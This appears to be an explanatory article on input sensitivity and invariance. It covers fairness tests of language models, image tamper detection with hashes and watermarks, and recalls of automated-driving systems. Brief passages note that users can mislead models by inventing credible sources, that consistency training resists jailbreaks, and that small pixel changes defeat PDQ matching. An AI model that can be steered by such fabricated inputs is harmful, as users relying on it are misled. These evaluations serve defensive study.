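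Let N be the number of questions that require a distinction, A the number of these on which the model picks the right group, and F the number of equal-treatment questions on which it wrongly picks one. The two scores are

DiffAware = A / N

CtxtAware = A / (A + F)

Guessing scores about one third on both DiffAware and CtxtAware. A model that always treats groups alike scores 0 on DiffAware. A model that makes every required distinction but also singles out a group in every equal-treatment question scores 1 on DiffAware and 0.5 on CtxtAware.

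Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two established fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had higher CtxtAware but not higher DiffAware. The researchers then gave three of the larger models four debiasing prompts, such as a request to be unbiased and avoid stereotypes. DiffAware fell in nearly every case, and some factual answers became wrong. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation might reply that neither sex was when told to be fair. Prompts that encouraged attention to group differences raised DiffAware on the value questions but generally lowered CtxtAware, which suggests the prompts only made the models more likely to distinguish between groups.

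These scores need careful interpretation. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) leaves out the factual half of the suite because a model may fail it for lack of factual knowledge. The other half depends on contested values, such as support for affirmative action at work. Scores can also change with the wording of the prompt. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) gave Gemma 2 9B the affirmative-action questions with 22 combinations of prompt wording, and the model's DiffAware score ranged from 0.02 to 0.83.

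Wang and colleagues' suite also omits medical reasons for treating groups differently. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) includes cases where such reasons apply among its 2,582 pairs of prompts, which differ only in race or sex. The researchers worked with domain experts to write a policy for labelling each pair, and GPT-5.6 Sol applied it. "Invariant" pairs, such as requests for cooking instructions, should get equivalent answers. "Dependent" pairs need different answers, for instance when sex changes a health risk. For "agnostic" pairs, either is acceptable. Of the 1,144 pairs from a health dataset, 881 were invariant, 87 dependent and 176 agnostic. The researchers acknowledge that the labels rest on contestable judgements.

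### Strict consistency or attention to context

Strict consistency is predictable and easy to check, since a tester only has to compare responses to two prompts and doesn't need to know the correct answer. It also protects against manipulation, because anyone can mislead a model that gives more weight to credible sources by inventing one. Shapira and colleagues found that most models gave a user's report of a lookup tool's result nearly as much weight as the result itself. BCT's effect on jailbreaks shows that the protection from consistency can be substantial.

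Good evidence also supports equal treatment as a default. Demir and colleagues examined a reward model, a network that scores answers during training. It usually gave an identical answer a higher score when the prompt mentioned a white person rather than a black person, or a man rather than a woman. It also gave higher scores to answers tailored to the group in the prompt, and ordinary training with it increased unwarranted differences in the trained language model's answers.

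But ignoring context can cause problems, as in the warfarin example, the lost corrections in Ma and colleagues' experiment and the false answers after debiasing prompts. Strict consistency makes most sense for cues that should not affect the answer, such as flattery. For personal facts, it also matters how much harm a false claim could do. A user who falsely claims to take warfarin gets needlessly cautious advice, but one who falsely claims to be a doctor might get dangerous information.

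Demir and colleagues tried to combine the two approaches in a 4-billion-parameter model by rewarding consistency only on the invariant pairs. Three AI judges rated its answers as more even-handed on those pairs, and better on the dependent pairs, than answers after ordinary training. However, the model did worse on Wang and colleagues' questions that require a distinction, and the gap between groups in a test of yes-or-no decisions was as large as after ordinary training.

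## Telling a re-saved image from a tampered one

Developers who train a chatbot to answer consistently can overlook which changes to the input should alter its answer. Anyone who checks whether an image is authentic has to decide at the start which changes matter. An insurer, court or newspaper wants to accept a picture that has been compressed, resized or converted to another format, but to flag one in which someone has replaced a face, a number or an object.

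Ordinary sharing changes an image file a great deal. Social networks typically convert an uploaded image to another format, resize it, enhance it and compress it as a JPEG, according to *Pay Less Attention to Deceptive Artifacts* (2025). The processing also varies by network and by image. For *TrueFake* (2025), researchers shared 60,000 images on each of three networks. Facebook adjusted the compression to each image, while X did not alter images of up to 768 by 768 pixels. Two copies of one photo can therefore look identical but differ greatly as files.

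### Cryptographic hashes

A cryptographic hash is a short string calculated from every bit of a file. The publisher calculates the hash of the original and stores it securely. A recipient later calculates the hash of their copy and compares the two. If a single data point changes, the hash changes completely, as *A study on the use of perceptual hashing to detect manipulation* (2023) explains. The difference between two hashes therefore doesn't show how large the edit was.

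This method almost never misses an edit, but it wrongly flags every re-saved copy as tampered with. The same sensitivity causes a different problem in searches for known illegal images, where changing one bit is enough to hide a file, as McKeown and Buchanan (2022) note in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*.

### Perceptual hashes and the choice of threshold

A perceptual hash is a short fingerprint that should change little if the image still looks much the same. A common 64-bit version, pHash, works roughly like this:

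1. Shrink the image and convert it to grey.
2. Describe it as a sum of coarse and fine patterns of light and dark, and keep the 64 numbers for the coarsest patterns.
3. Write 1 for each number above the median and 0 for each of the others.
4. Count the bits in which two fingerprints differ, and accept the images as the same if the count is no higher than a threshold.

For unrelated images, each pair of bits is like two coin tosses, so about 32 of the 64 differ.

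In a hypothetical example, a re-saved copy of an invoice differs from the original in 6 bits, while a forged copy with one digit of the amount changed differs in 4.

| Highest distance accepted | Re-saved copy, 6 bits | Forged copy, 4 bits | Unrelated image, about 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Rejected (false alarm) | Rejected | Rejected |
| 5 | Rejected (false alarm) | Accepted (miss) | Rejected |
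| 10 | Accepted | Accepted (miss) | Rejected |

The threshold must be at least 6 to accept the re-saved copy and below 4 to reject the forgery, so no threshold does both, for the same reason that no norm bound could under a misaligned distance. The forgery can be closer because it alters a few pixels in one place, while re-saving alters pixels everywhere and can push any number near the median to the other side of it. A threshold of 10 is still good at rejecting unrelated images. If the bits were independent fair coin tosses, about one unrelated pair in 100 million would pass.

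McKeown and Buchanan altered 250,000 photos and measured how many bits of each fingerprint changed. The table gives the averages for pHash and for two longer fingerprints, Apple's NeuralHash and Facebook's PDQ.

| Change | pHash, 64 bits | NeuralHash, 96 bits | PDQ, 256 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy JPEG compression | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Reduction to a 96-pixel thumbnail | 1.6 | 7.8 | 18.5 |
| Small logo added in a corner | 7.9 | 5.3 | 26.3 |
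| 5% cropped from each side | 10.8 | 5.8 | 83.3 |
| Unrelated image | 31.4 | 47.7 | 128.0 |

Compression alone usually changes a fingerprint less than in the invented example. But a light crop moves all three fingerprints further than an added logo does, and for NeuralHash so does a thumbnail. The averages also hide a lot of overlap. With pHash, 16% of the compressed copies no longer had exactly the same fingerprint as the original, while 4.5% of the copies with a logo did. Even a threshold of zero would therefore make both errors. (McKeown and Buchanan counted the logo as a harmless change, but a forged stamp of that size could have a similar effect.)

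*Digital Fingerprinting on Multimedia* (2024), a survey, recommends perceptual hashes for authentication because they are sensitive to minor modifications, but the most thorough recent test suggests otherwise. In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) made 6,000 partly edited product photos and checked whether each still matched its original. With SSCD, a neural network trained to find copies, 99% of the photos still matched when the edit covered 1% of the picture, and 33% matched when it covered a quarter. They conclude that such a fingerprint, which is meant to find the original despite changes, is "by design, not a tamper detector".

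PDQ makes considerable errors even when it is used to find copies of known images. Kazempourradi and colleagues used it to search a collection of 98,985 images for the originals of altered copies. The copies covered 35 kinds of alteration, from compression to heavy cropping and added captions. PDQ found the right original for 49.5% of the copies, and it wrongly matched 1.0% of the pictures that had no original in the collection. It matched nearly all the copies that had only been compressed or resized, but none that had been cropped to 70% of their width and height.

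The researchers had first removed near-copies from the collection, such as photos of the same ring with a different stone. When they left these in and counted them as different products, they needed a much stricter threshold, and PDQ found only 21.4% of the copies. *Dataset Collections* (2026) similarly reports that, at one threshold, 99% of the medical image pairs flagged as duplicates were duplicates, but so were about a quarter of the sampled unflagged pairs.

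Deliberate evasion is even easier. When Kazempourradi and colleagues allowed changes of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255, PDQ failed to match 22% of the attacked images. With changes of up to 8 levels, it failed to match 97%.

### Semi-fragile watermarks

A semi-fragile watermark is a hidden signal that should survive ordinary processing and break when someone edits the content. *DeepForgeSeal* (2025) describes these watermarks as self-contained integrity checks. They work in three steps:

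1. Before publication, a neural network hides a known pattern of bits in the image through tiny changes to its pixels.
2. Later, a second network tries to read the pattern from a copy.
3. If it recovers enough of the pattern, the system accepts the copy. Otherwise it flags the copy as tampered.

Developers decide which image changes count as harmless when they choose the training examples. In *FaceSigns* (2022), the watermark had to survive JPEG compression at several strengths and become unreadable after simulated tampering with the face. *FaceSigns* acknowledges that no set of training examples can include every harmless or harmful change.

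*FractalForensics* (Wang, Liu and Cheng, 2025) compared several of these watermarks on portraits. The table shows how much of each watermark's pattern was recovered after three kinds of ordinary processing, and the highest average recovery after any of eight methods of swapping or animating a face.

| Watermark | JPEG | Added noise | Resizing | Face manipulation, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SepMark | 99.9% | 54.5% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
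| FaceSigns | 96.7% | 52.1% | 96.7% | 51.8% |
| EditGuard | 80.0% | 58.4% | 3.5% | 50.7% |
| FractalForensics | 100.0% | 99.8% | 98.0% | 81.3% |

SepMark has the same problem as the invented invoice, because any threshold low enough to accept a typical noisy photo would also accept a typical image from one of the face-swapping methods. EditGuard's pattern survives face swapping better than resizing.

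FractalForensics, the researchers' own method, shows a clear gap between recovery after harmless edits and recovery after face manipulations, although its training included no face manipulations. The gap was smaller on a second collection of portraits, where recovery was 97.2% after resizing and 91.5% after one kind of face swap.

A smaller edit would be harder to catch from the overall recovery rate. At the resolution used in the table, FractalForensics divides a picture into 64 patches and hides four bits in each. An edit that destroyed one patch would leave 98.4% of the bits intact, slightly more than resizing does on average. The method therefore also marks which patches have lost their bits. A single damaged patch over a number in the picture is more suspicious than scattered damage.

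*VeriOrigin* (2026) applies a watermark of this kind to document pages, where the forged field covered a median of 0.8% of the page. The test scores the map of altered pixels by F1, calculated over pixels instead of words, where 1 is a perfect map. The watermark located these small forgeries very well on unprocessed pages, scoring 0.955, but its score fell to 0.319 after mild JPEG compression (quality 90) and to 0.139 at quality 70.

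### Detecting edits without a watermark or an original

Most images that reach an insurer have no watermark, so a detector has to look for traces of editing. Some of the most useful traces come from compression. JPEG cuts an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block by 64 numbers, divides these by the entries of a quantisation table and rounds the results. If someone pastes in text from another file and saves the page again, the pasted area will have been rounded differently from the rest. Re-saving the whole page rounds everything again and can obscure the difference.

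Ronfleux-Corail, Bernard and colleagues (2026), in *DocQT*, studied this problem at MAIF, a French insurer that receives over 100,000 claims documents a month. MAIF's files contained 859 different quantisation tables, while most public test sets contain one. The researchers trained two networks, FFDN and Mesorch, to locate altered text, using either standard tables or the insurer's. Only FFDN receives the table as an input. They scored the networks by F1 for altered pixels in artificially forged documents.

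| Network and training tables | Not re-saved | Re-saved with standard tables | Re-saved with insurer's tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFDN, standard | 0.927 | 0.633 | 0.708 |
| FFDN, insurer's | 0.954 | 0.647 | 0.853 |
| Mesorch, standard | 0.751 | 0.676 | 0.703 |
| Mesorch, insurer's | 0.818 | 0.578 | 0.704 |

Training on realistic tables helped FFDN a lot with the insurer's kind of compression. It also reduced false alarms on genuine MAIF documents re-saved with the insurer's tables, where the share of pixels wrongly flagged fell from 2.3 to 0.9 in 10,000. (The paper reports a larger reduction, but compares documents with and without re-saving.) Since F1 rose as well, the network probably became better at telling forgery from compression, not just less likely to flag anything. Mesorch gained nothing under the same conditions, so realistic training examples helped only when the network also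 had information about how the file had been compressed.

We can't tell from a low pixel rate how many genuine documents a system would flag. At 100,000 documents a month, wrongly flagging 1% would add 1,000 cases for staff to check. The networks also learned mostly from artificial forgeries. On documents that people had altered by hand, no version scored above 0.074, even without re-saving.

Detectors of manipulated faces have similar trouble. *Pay Less Attention to Deceptive Artifacts* points out that the edges of JPEG blocks can resemble traces of a deepfake. Wang and colleagues tested four watermark-free detectors on manipulated portraits and on genuine ones that had undergone ordinary processing. The average area under the curve was between 55% and 67%, where guessing gives 50%.

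A detector trained on repeatedly compressed images can become insensitive to compression and still be poor at detecting tampering. In *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (2025), one such detector had an area under the curve of 0.67 on images with a repainted region, both before and after JPEG compression at quality 80 and 60. The detectors in that study performed especially poorly on small repainted areas.

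### Vision-language models and altered identity cards

Vidit, Korshunov and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Text Manipulation in Images using Vision Language Models*, asked VLMs to detect altered text on invented identity cards. They printed the cards, photographed them, and used an image generator to change text in the photos. They tested the models on 786 altered and 786 unaltered images. In the prompt, they told the models to ignore flaws from printing and photography, such as uneven lighting, and to report only later digital changes.

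With lower-resolution images, GPT-4o's F1 score was 0.50 for altered cards and 0.74 for genuine ones. With higher-resolution images, the scores were 0.86 and 0.84. Because the two groups were the same size, these scores imply that GPT-4o flagged about 34% of altered cards and 3% of genuine ones at the lower resolution, and about 92% and 22% at the higher one. The extra detail helped the model distinguish the two groups, raising d′ from about 1.5 to 2.2, but the model also became much more inclined to call a card altered. A bank using it at the higher resolution would have wrongly questioned about one honest customer in five.

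By the same calculation, the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B flagged about 25% of altered cards and 2% of genuine ones. FakeShield, a VLM trained to detect manipulated images, did no better than guessing.

These models are now old, and there is less evidence on newer ones. In *AEGIS* (2026), a test on scientific images, GPT-5.1 correctly identified the type of manipulation 60% of the time. When the prompt included worked examples, its accuracy fell to 27%.

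### Locating the edit

If the original is available, software can align the copy with it and compare the two directly. Kazempourradi and colleagues did this with their partly edited product photos. They set the threshold so that the software marked 1% of pixels as edited in unedited copies processed the same way. A slightly blurred comparison of pixels had an F1 of 0.75 overall and 0.93 for replaced text. It scored 0.56 when a neural network had filled an area with plausible background, partly because such a fill can change very few pixels.

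Comparing a separate PDQ fingerprint for each tile scored only 0.04, because JPEG compression alone changed the tiles' fingerprints. The software also has to find the original before it can compare the two images, and when it used PDQ to do this, the pixel comparison's score fell from 0.75 to 0.53.

A map of the edit shows a reviewer where to look, which helps when less than 1% of the page has changed, but it doesn't show whether the change matters. Ronfleux-Corail and colleagues note that people legitimately highlight, annotate and watermark documents. Highlighting an amount may alter more pixels than changing one of its digits, but only the new digit changes what the insurer owes.

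### Signed records of edits

Another approach is to record edits as they happen. The main open standard, C2PA, attaches a signed record, called a manifest, to a media file:

1. A camera or editing program records where the image came from and which edits it made.
2. It adds a cryptographic hash of the image and signs the record with a secret key.
3. A recipient's software checks the signature and recalculates the hash.

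If someone later alters the record or the protected part of the image, the check fails. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) notes that the standard allows some bits of a file to be left out of the hash, so changes to those bits go undetected.

C2PA links an image to its record with a cryptographic hash, so re-saving the image breaks the link. A screenshot loses the record altogether. C2PA therefore lets software look up a lost record through a watermark or fingerprint. In tests by Kazempourradi and colleagues, a watermark led to the right record for 62% of altered copies, a fingerprint for 61%, and at least one of the two for 69%. The lookup shows only which original a copy came from. To find out whether someone has since changed a digit, the recipient still has to distinguish an edit from compression.

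Even an intact record can't reveal events that nobody recorded or establish that the scene was real (*Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, 2026). Its value also depends on how far people trust the signer (*Media Integrity and Authentication*, 2026). *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) examines images whose signed record describes human editing but whose watermark contradicts it.

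Even a complete and accurate record of edits lists only the operations, not how they affected the picture's meaning. The entry "cropped" applies whether the photographer trimmed some empty sky or cut out the person a politician was shaking hands with. To tell whether the crop changed the meaning, someone has to compare the versions and know what the picture is supposed to prove.

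## Road hazards and signals missed by driving systems

A driving system may have only a second or two to judge whether a dark shape ahead is a shadow, a plastic bag or a person. It can't brake hard for every such shape, because a sudden stop on a fast road can cause a rear-end crash. Developers therefore filter out doubtful detections, but a filter that is too strict will also remove real hazards.

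### Where a signal can be lost

When children board or leave an American school bus, the driver turns on flashing red lights and extends a stop sign on an arm. Other cars must stop and wait until the arm goes back in. The table shows how a driving system could fail to obey the sign at each stage of its work.

| Stage | Task | How the stop arm could be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Record the scene with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light | A parked van hides the arm |
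| Classification | Label the objects | The software labels the bus as a lorry |
| Tracking | Link detections of the same object over time | The software treats the bus as new and loses the record of its flashing lights |
| Prediction | Estimate what others will do next | The software predicts that the bus is about to leave |
| Planning | Choose a path and speed | A rule against blocking traffic outranks the rule to wait |

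The car drives past the bus whichever stage failed, so a video from the street can't show which one it was. Excessive invariance would mean that some part of the system gives the same output whether the bus's stop arm is out or in. Investigators need the system's internal records to establish that.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

Such records exist for a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018, when a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, obtained the car's data. The table is based on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

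| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
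| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the woman in time, but the software never labelled her as a pedestrian. Each time the software changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions, so it had no record that she was moving across the road. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that objects labelled "other" would stay still. It also was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company trained its human operators to expect them.

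The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay for emergencies that needed braking harder than 7 m/s², because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The delay was meant to let the software check the hazard and give the human operator a chance to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. By the time it ended, hard braking could no longer prevent the crash, and in that situation the software was designed only to give an alert and slow the car gradually. The car hit the woman at about 39 mph.

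A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows that braking without the delay, at up to 7 m/s², would still have led to an impact at about 35 mph, because the software also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. With the looser limit that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. The four seconds of wrong predictions before the emergency had used up most of the time the car had to stop.

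The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding. The investigators also blamed weak safety practices at Uber.

The crash suggests too much sensitivity at the classification stage rather than excessive invariance, because the label kept changing although the object was the same person throughout. The system missed the hazard because a rule erased her history when the label changed.

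Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, removed the delay, and allowed hard braking even when braking could only soften an impact. The company reported no increase in false alarms. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because Uber was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

### Unneeded braking and an altered sign

Drivers often call sudden braking for no real hazard "phantom braking". Rear-end crashes may help explain why Uber was concerned about it. According to the company's records, its test cars were in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves in the 18 months before the Tempe crash, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't state how many of those 25 followed unneeded braking.

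A false alarm can also make a car speed up, as it did in the 2020 demonstration with the taped 35 mph sign. Having a car react to smaller changes in what it detects, as a precaution, would not prevent this error and might make it more common. A better safeguard is to compare the speed read from the sign with the road's usual limit, or to accept a lower limit at once but require more evidence for a much higher one.

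### Waymo and stopped school buses

The longest public record of missed signals concerns Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation after a media report of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the car came from a side street, crossed in front of the bus near children who were getting off, and then passed the extended stop arm. *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin* reports Waymo's explanation that the bus partly blocked the driveway and the car could not see the bus's lights or stop sign, which would mean that the car's sensors never picked up the signal.

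Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), gives a different cause for the fault behind its recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December 2025. It says the cars had stopped or were stopping for school buses, then moved off too early. The software already had a feature for keeping out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users, it began to calculate that a waiting car might be blocking the bus, so the car drove on to clear the way.

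According to this account, the system had responded to the bus, and the failure came from prediction and the priority of two rules. The filing is therefore no evidence that a network had learned to ignore stop arms. Between 5 and 17 November 2025, Waymo installed a fix that stopped the rule about blocking from outranking the duty to wait. The company reported 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

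Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 school bus violations by Waymo cars during the 2025–26 school year and told NHTSA that five had happened after the update. Waymo said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that in one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

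At least one case also involved a human operator. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) describes a car in Austin that stopped behind a bus, received help from an operator in Michigan and then passed the bus with its stop arms still out. The NTSB is examining the Austin incidents and has not yet determined a probable cause, so it is not yet clear whether the operator, the software or the exchange between them was at fault.

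On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the recall had worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the filing, in which the agency said "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March".

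The filing shows that cars went on passing stopped school buses after the fix, but not why, or that the rate of violations stayed the same. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and almost a year passed between the fix and the query, so most incidents could have happened after the fix even if they had become rarer. Calculating a miss rate requires knowing how often the cars met a stopped school bus. NHTSA asked Waymo for that number in December 2025, but even the total count of incidents in the new query is confidential.

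Waymo's reply is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because a car can pass a bus without getting a citation. The earliest incident in the company's recall filing happened on 22 September 2025 and did not lead to one.

### Floods, construction zones and police signals

Waymo issued several more recalls in 2026 because its cars failed to respond properly to hazards or signals. The accounts describe failures at different stages of the driving system, and some don't identify the stage.

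| Recall | Reported behaviour | Stage it points to |
|---|---|---|
| May, flooded lanes | Cars detected water that might be too deep but slowed without stopping | Planning |
| June, freeway construction zones | Cars drove in at speed | Recognition, planning or both |
| November, closed freeway lanes | Cars entered closed lanes | Not clear |
| November, police hand signals | Cars did not stay stopped | Not clear |

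Flooding is the clearest case. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that a car "may slow but not stop" after detecting the water, so the software identified the hazard but responded too weakly.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the construction-zone incidents to wrongly prioritising other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". Six of the 13 incidents happened in Phoenix in April. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the other seven happened on 18 May in the San Francisco Bay Area, where cars drove between the cones that closed a lane. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* quotes Waymo as saying that the Phoenix cars "did not recognize" ramp-closure signs and drove past them.

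The Phoenix statement comes closest in these records to being evidence of excessive invariance, but it is ambiguous. The cars may have had a poor view of the signs, or the software may have detected the signs without linking them to the ramp. Comparing the software's outputs for the same ramp with and without the signs would help settle the question.

Waymo began installing a software update on 16 June, according to the recall summary *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). The update was meant to help cars detect construction zones and stay out of them. But Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the company later counted eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or injury. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from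 the state's freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips everywhere. Stopping these trips prevents both missed lane closures and unneeded braking on freeways, but passengers lose the service.

Both November recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. Waymo did not yet have a remedy for the recall over hand signals. The cars did not *stay* stopped, which may mean that they first obeyed the officer, as they had first stopped for the school buses, but Rivers gives no cause. These recalls don't show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous overall than human drivers. The company says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes.

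### Setting the threshold by cost

A driving system's best threshold for responding to uncertain evidence depends on how much harm each error would do. Let p be the probability that a detected hazard is real, M the cost of missing it and F the cost of braking for nothing. If hard braking always prevents the crash, then

expected cost of braking = (1 − p) × F

expected cost of carrying on = p × M

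Braking is better when p > F / (F + M), where p is the probability that an object is hazardous, F is the harm from braking unnecessarily, and M is the harm from failing to brake for a hazard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that M is 1,000 and F is 10. The car should then brake whenever p exceeds about 1%, even if nearly all its hard stops are for harmless objects. A heavy lorry close behind makes unnecessary braking more dangerous. If that raises F to 100, the threshold rises to about 9%.

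A car can also slow gently. Suppose the loss from slowing is 1 if there is no hazard and 300 if there is one, since slowing makes a crash less likely or less severe. The table gives the expected losses when p is 5%.

| Action | Clear road behind | Lorry close behind |
|---|---|---|
| Brake hard | 9.5 | 95 |
| Slow gently | 16 | 16 |
| Carry on | 50 | 50 |

The car should brake hard on the clear road but slow gently in front of the lorry. In Tempe, the alternating labels were a sign that the software could not identify the object. If the car had begun slowing at a mild 2 m/s² when the labels started to alternate, 3.8 seconds before impact, it would have reached the point of impact almost a second later and at about 24 mph, giving the woman more time to get out of the way.

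The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the car is already doing. When a car has stopped behind a school bus, waiting too long causes a delay and perhaps some annoyance, but leaving too early could kill a child, so even a small chance that children are still crossing is enough reason to wait. But the formula can't help if the software's estimate of p is badly wrong. In Tempe, the software predicted until the last moments that the woman would stay out of the car's path, so a lower braking threshold might have made little difference.

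### More sensors, better maps and rare scenes

A second sensor can reduce both kinds of error if it responds to something the first does not. Suppose that 2% of the dark shapes a camera reports are solid obstacles. With the 1% threshold above, a car that relied on the camera alone would brake for all of them. If the car also has a radar whose echo is 20 times as likely from an obstacle as from a shadow, an echo raises the probability of an obstacle to about 29%. If a missing echo is a tenth as likely from an obstacle as from a shadow, it lowers the probability to about 0.2%. The car can then brake for the shapes with an echo and ignore most of the others. This calculation assumes that the two sensors don't fail together, as they could in heavy rain or spray.

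Uber's car had cameras, radar and lidar, but their data all went into the software that discarded the woman's tracking history. A separate braking system would have been a stronger safeguard. The car, a Volvo, came with one, but Uber had turned it off during automated driving, partly because its radar could interfere with Uber's. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors, and its system avoided the crash in 17. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. But when either of two systems can trigger the brakes, a false alarm from either one can make the car brake unnecessarily.

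A driving system can check what it detects against a map. If the map lists a 35 mph limit, that would make a reading of 85 suspicious. Relying on the map could also make the car slow to accept a real change, and ordinary maps are likely to be wrong around roadworks and closed lanes. The operator can update the map in advance for planned works. Waymo described the Phoenix zones as "pre-planned", so advance warning may have been possible there. According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo updated its maps and restricted driving in bad weather while it worked on a permanent remedy for flooded lanes.

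Ordinary driving may not reveal failures in rare scenes. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash there. Developers can instead stage or simulate rare scenes in pairs that call for different responses. For example, a car should wait behind a bus with its stop arm out and continue once the arm is in and the lights are off. Some trials should include another priority vehicle that the waiting car might be blocking, to test for the fault behind Waymo's recall.

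Even a perfect test result leaves some doubt. A system that wrongly passes 1% of stopped buses has about a 5% chance of completing 300 independent trials without a mistake. If a fleet using this system met 1,000 stopped buses a day, it would illegally pass about ten of them.
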